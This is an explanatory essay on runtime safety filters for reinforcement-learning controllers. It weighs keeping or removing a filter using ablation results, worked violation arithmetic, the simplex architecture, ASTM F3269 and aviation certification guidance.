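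An RTA filter predicts the system's angle at the end of the chosen interval. If the angle would exceed a threshold, a classical backup controller takes over with the shortest possible interval, and the agent loses 100 points. The researchers compared this with two alternatives. One replaced the override with an adaptive penalty based on the same prediction, and the other had neither the override nor the penalty. The average intervals, over three training runs each, were:

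| Task | Override and penalty | Adaptive penalty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 0.222 s |

Removing both parts shortened the intervals by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. That comparison alone can't show which part mattered, but the middle column suggests that a penalty can't replace the override. On the quadrotor, the policy with only a penalty also spent 35% of its time steps beyond the angle threshold.

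The filter probably helped mainly during training. In the tests, it intervened on at most 2% of steps on average, too few to explain such large differences directly. The filter may have let the agent try long intervals that it would otherwise have learned to avoid, by taking over before a long wait ended in failure.

In a more complex task with a quadrotor in three dimensions, training without the override and penalty hardly changed the interval but roughly doubled a measure of how much the quadrotor rolled. The filter never intervened when the policy trained with it was tested, so the difference must come from training. But each version was trained only once, so the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

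The filter did not help every algorithm. The results above used DQN, or SAC for the three-dimensional quadrotor. On the pendulum, PPO with the same filter never got its average interval above 0.09 seconds. Some runs settled near the shortest interval, while others triggered the filter on as many as 80% of steps. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the large, rare penalties are easier to learn from with a replay buffer, which PPO lacks.

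### The same policies without their filters

None of the studies by Oh and colleagues, the touchdown team or the FAITH team ran a filter-trained policy with its filter off. The humanoid's 80.4% safety rate without a filter comes from a different policy that never had one, so the gap between it and 99.95% doesn't measure how much a filter-trained policy depends on its filter.

The theorems don't fill this gap, because they concern only executed actions. In FAITH's line task, the reward increases towards points outside the permitted range, and a good filter lets the policy keep pushing outwards at the edge without penalty. A policy trained this way would probably leave the range soon after losing its filter, although nobody has tested this.

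The result was more encouraging for the three-dimensional quadrotor, whose filter never intervened in 100 test flights. Those flights would have gone identically without it. But a filter that rarely intervenes in normal conditions may intervene often when the system is disturbed. The pendulum's filter intervened on 0.04% of steps in calm conditions, and on 88.5% when a constant force equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum pushed the pendulum.

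## Choosing between a permanent filter and a temporary one

Whether to remove a filter depends on how safe the policy is without it, how reliable the filter is, what it costs to run, and how much harm a violation would cause.

### The case for keeping the filter

A sound filter's protection doesn't depend on the policy, which matters most when the policy receives an input unlike anything in its training data. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that policies fail without warning in such cases, because they output an action as usual. The filter only has to check whether the proposed action is safe, so it doesn't need to detect that the input is unfamiliar to the policy.

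A simple filter is also much easier to verify than a policy. An engineer can check the speed cap at the wall with a few lines of algebra, but can't check a policy network with a million weights that way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they aim to minimise the trust placed in it.

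Not every filter has this advantage. The filters in *FAITH* and the touchdown game are themselves neural networks, so a developer who keeps one has to trust two networks, the policy and the filter.

A permanent filter also makes the policy easier to replace, because the filter's verification still holds for the new policy. Hobbs and colleagues note that verification methods for new kinds of controller have trailed the controllers by years to decades, so a filter can bring new controllers into use sooner. Without a filter, the team has to run a new set of safety tests every time it retrains the policy. It has to retest task performance in either case.

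A permanent filter does not have to reduce performance, since Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can match the best safe policy.

### The case for removing it

The most practical objection to a permanent filter is computing time. Gadipudi and colleagues tested a joint filter for twenty robots that takes a third of each control period. Other filters are fast enough that this hardly matters. Römer and colleagues measured 0.20 milliseconds for one check by their path-consistent filter and 0.64 for a CBF filter, although recalculating the robot's intended path took about 5 milliseconds more. Computing time is therefore a strong reason to remove the filter for large teams of robots and for small onboard computers that must solve hard optimisation problems, but a weak one for a single robot arm with a workstation beside it.

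A filter also needs information that may be available only in simulation, such as exact positions, the friction of the floor or what the other robots are about to do. Suppose a robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.15 metres. To stay safe, the filter has to subtract 0.15 metres from every reading, so the robot can't work close to a wall even when the reading is right. A developer who plans to remove the filter after training can give it exact information from the simulator. But the policy still has to rely on the inaccurate sensor once it is deployed, and there is no guarantee that it has learned to allow for the error.

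A filter that guarantees safety can also be over-cautious because it must assume the worst about whatever it can't predict. In a warehouse, it may stop a robot whenever a person stands near its path, because that person could step forward. A policy trained among realistic simulated people may learn that someone facing a shelf rarely steps forward, and keep driving. Without the filter, the robot gets more work done but occasionally takes a risk that the filter would have blocked. However, removing the filter won't help if the policy has already learned its caution from correction penalties or from imitating the filter.

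Finally, a single network is simpler than a network with a filter around it. It has no solver that might fail to return an answer and no switching that might cause chattering, and the developer tests the same version that runs. This makes the system easier to describe but not necessarily easier to certify. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that analysing a learned model in isolation is insufficient for safety-critical aircraft, because the model interacts with other components and with its surroundings. They add that existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems.

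### An example with 10,000 dangerous decisions

Suppose a system faces 10,000 dangerous decisions, meaning decisions where at least one available action would cause a violation. A policy that depends on its filter chooses such an action 30% of the time, while a policy that has learned the constraint does so 0.3% of the time. The filter stops every unsafe action when it is working, but it is absent on 0.1% of decisions because it has crashed, answered too late or met a situation it wasn't designed for. If these absences have nothing to do with what the policy proposes, then:

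expected violations = 10,000 × share of dangerous decisions without the filter × policy's error rate

| System | Dangerous decisions without the filter | Policy's error rate | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-safe policy with filter | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Dependent policy with filter | 0.1% | 30% | 3 |
| Trained-safe policy, no filter | 100% | 0.3% | 30 |
| Dependent policy, no filter | 100% | 30% | 3,000 |

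With these numbers, the dependent policy with its filter causes a tenth as many violations as the much better policy without one. A developer who spends months training a policy to be safe and then removes the filter has therefore made the system less safe. The two options cause the same number of violations when the filter is absent on 1% of dangerous decisions.

#### When the filter fails at the wrong moment

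A filter may fail more often in dangerous situations than in safe ones. A solver is most likely to run out of time in a crowd, where it has the most constraints to satisfy, and dust or glare can hide the obstacle the filter is supposed to detect.

Suppose the 10,000 dangerous decisions are part of a million decisions in all, and the filter is absent on 1,000 of the million. An operator who measures only overall availability will record 99.9% however those absences are distributed, but the number of violations depends on how many of them fall on dangerous decisions:

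| Absences during dangerous decisions | Dependent policy with filter | Trained-safe policy with filter | Trained-safe policy, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 3 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 30 |

In the last row, the dependent policy with its filter is ten times worse than the trained-safe policy without one. The trained-safe policy with a filter is the best choice in every row.

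A policy trained to be safe can lose its lead over a dependent one if the filter fails on the same decisions as the policy. This could happen if both rely on one camera and the sun blinds it. In the first row, the filter is absent for ten dangerous decisions. If the policy trained to be safe errs on all ten, it commits ten violations, as many as the dependent policy. Giving the filter its own sensor makes such shared failures less likely.

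*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* investigates another response, making the filter more conservative when a monitor estimates that the policy is less trustworthy on the current input. This should help when the policy is unreliable but the filter is still sound. The filter keeps intervening outside the conditions it was designed for, but its guarantees no longer hold there.

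#### When the filter causes violations

The example also assumes that the filter never makes things worse. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter on robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. The filter used an exact simulator to predict what each action would do. It raised the share of safe episodes for all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4% of 500 episodes. The filter made 122 of those unsafe episodes safe, but it also made 7 safe episodes unsafe, about 3.5% of those that were safe without it.

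That is an excellent trade for a policy that fails in most episodes. For a policy that fails in only 1% of episodes, the same 3.5% would do more harm than good, although a safer policy would presumably trigger the filter less often. A filter therefore has to be more accurate to be worth keeping on a safer policy. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the trained-safe policy is safer without the filter if the filter itself causes a violation on more than about 0.3% of dangerous decisions. For the dependent policy, the limit is about 30%.

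### Filters in engineering practice

#### The simplex architecture

Engineers adopted permanent filters long before they used them on learned policies. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described what is now called the simplex architecture, which switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Run time assurance systems that switch to a backup controller follow the same design. The switch only needs to check whether the high-assurance controller could handle the result of the high-performance controller's command, not whether the command is correct.

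#### The ASTM standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this idea into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function", including a learned policy, that its makers didn't develop under accepted aviation processes. Four components surround the function: an input manager that checks the sensor data, a safety monitor that checks for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions that can take over, and a switch that selects which output the aircraft uses. The developer must build these four components to the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

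The standard defines two limits. If the aircraft crosses the inner one, the monitor activates a recovery function. If it crosses the outer one, the run time assurance has failed. The gap between the two limits must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with a total delay of 0.3 seconds travels 3 metres before it begins to turn, so the gap must be 3 metres plus the space it needs for the turn.

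The developer must also calculate where the protection works:

coverage = (conditions where some monitor works) ∩ (conditions where some recovery function works)

For example, if a drone's monitor works only in daylight and its recovery manoeuvre works only in winds below 10 metres per second, the system's coverage is daylight flight in winds below that speed. ASTM requires the aircraft to use the system only within its coverage. In the example with 10,000 decisions, a dangerous decision at night would count as unfiltered, even if the filter's software was running perfectly.

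The standard recommends that developers keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent frequent switching back and forth, and avoid using run time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. The last recommendation is not a requirement, but it counts against deliberately deploying a policy that proposes unsafe actions 30% of the time. However, the standard allows developers to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is the easy replacement that advocates of permanent filters want.

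#### Ground collision avoidance

The standard's main worked example is ground collision avoidance, the kind of system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the Air Force's version detects an imminent crash by comparing the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

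*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. An overcautious filter that interrupts low flying for no reason would hinder pilots' work, and they might well stop trusting it.

In the standard's terms, the pilot is the unassured complex function. But pilots know how to avoid the ground without help, so the filter is a backup for a competent controller. Their competence still matters because the system, according to AFRL, can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, which leaves 2%. If pilots relied on it so heavily that such emergencies became 50 times as common, as many would die as before the system was introduced.

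#### Current guidance on learned controllers

Aviation regulators are still deciding how to approve learned components. They grade software by how much harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept learned components only below level B, and only if they are trained offline by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to start with models that stop learning before deployment. Its pathfinder project was a level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot.

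The joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are developing has similar limits. According to a presentation of the draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning at level C or below, which would exclude a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Distillation might fit better, since training a network to imitate a filter's labels is supervised learning, but nobody appears to have tested this with a regulator.

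Guidance for reinforcement learning has begun to appear. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and operations where no human is present, and invited comments until August. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published the same month, assessed run time assurance as one way to reduce the risk of learned systems and called for new standards specific to AI.

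Adding a filter does not automatically make a learned policy easier to approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA does not allow less rigour merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. But removing the filter makes approval even harder, because the policy must then meet the system's safety requirements by itself, and neither the published standard nor the draft offers a settled way to show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning does so.

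### When each choice is reasonable

Deploying a dependent policy with a permanent filter is reasonable if the filter covers all the conditions in which the system will operate and the system can stop safely when the filter fails. A warehouse robot can cut its motors as soon as the filter misses a deadline, so most of the three violations in the example would become harmless stops. A drone in flight cannot stop as safely, so it needs either a recovery function that works without the filter or a policy that is safe enough to continue alone.

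Removing the filter is reasonable if the filter can't run reliably in the field and tests show that the policy's own violation rate is acceptable for the harm involved. Thirty violations in 10,000 dangerous decisions may be fine for a small robot that bumps into furniture, but not for one that could injure somebody. Even where the rate is acceptable, running the filter has to be enough of a burden to justify the extra failures without it. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, the best policy failed in about 7% of layouts with the filter off and 1% with it on.

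Where a filter can run reliably, the best choice is usually to train the policy to be safe on its own and keep the filter as a backup. This takes some extra training and often lowers task performance a little, but in the example it gives the fewest violations unless the filter causes too many of its own. The backup can be simpler than the training filter. Twenty robots that can't run a joint filter could each have an emergency brake that uses only the robot's own distance sensor. If those brakes caught half of the trained-safe policy's errors and caused none, they would cut the 30 violations to 15.

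A permanent filter also provides a warning when something changes. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A rising number of filter interventions is one sign of either. A developer who removes the filter can keep this signal by applying the filter to recorded data after each run and counting the actions it would have corrected.

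### What to report before removing a filter

The developer should start with the frozen, paired tests described earlier, including a comparison policy that never had a filter. The decision to remove the filter also needs these measurements:

- **Violations per dangerous decision with the filter off,** separately for each training run, with their severity and an upper confidence limit. An average over all decisions can look good simply because most of them were easy.
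- **The same figure under realistic faults,** such as sensor noise, delays and pushes. The pendulum policy whose filter intervened on 0.04% of steps in calm conditions would have passed a test that left these out.
- **How often the filter is absent, late or outside its coverage during dangerous decisions,** and how often the policy errs on those same decisions.
- **How often the filter intervenes needlessly, and how often it causes a violation.** Without these figures, nobody can tell whether removing it would make the system safer.
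- **What happens when the filter fails partway through a run.** A test that switches it off at the start doesn't show whether the policy can take over at full speed beside an obstacle.

The number of tests limits how safe a developer can claim a policy is. If a policy makes n independent dangerous decisions without a violation, the developer can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 3/n. The dependent policy with its filter had 3 violations in 10,000 decisions, so showing that a policy without a filter is at least as safe takes about 10,000 dangerous decisions with no violations. Showing that it is at least as safe as the trained-safe policy with its filter takes about a million. Decisions within one run are rarely independent, so the number needed in practice is higher.
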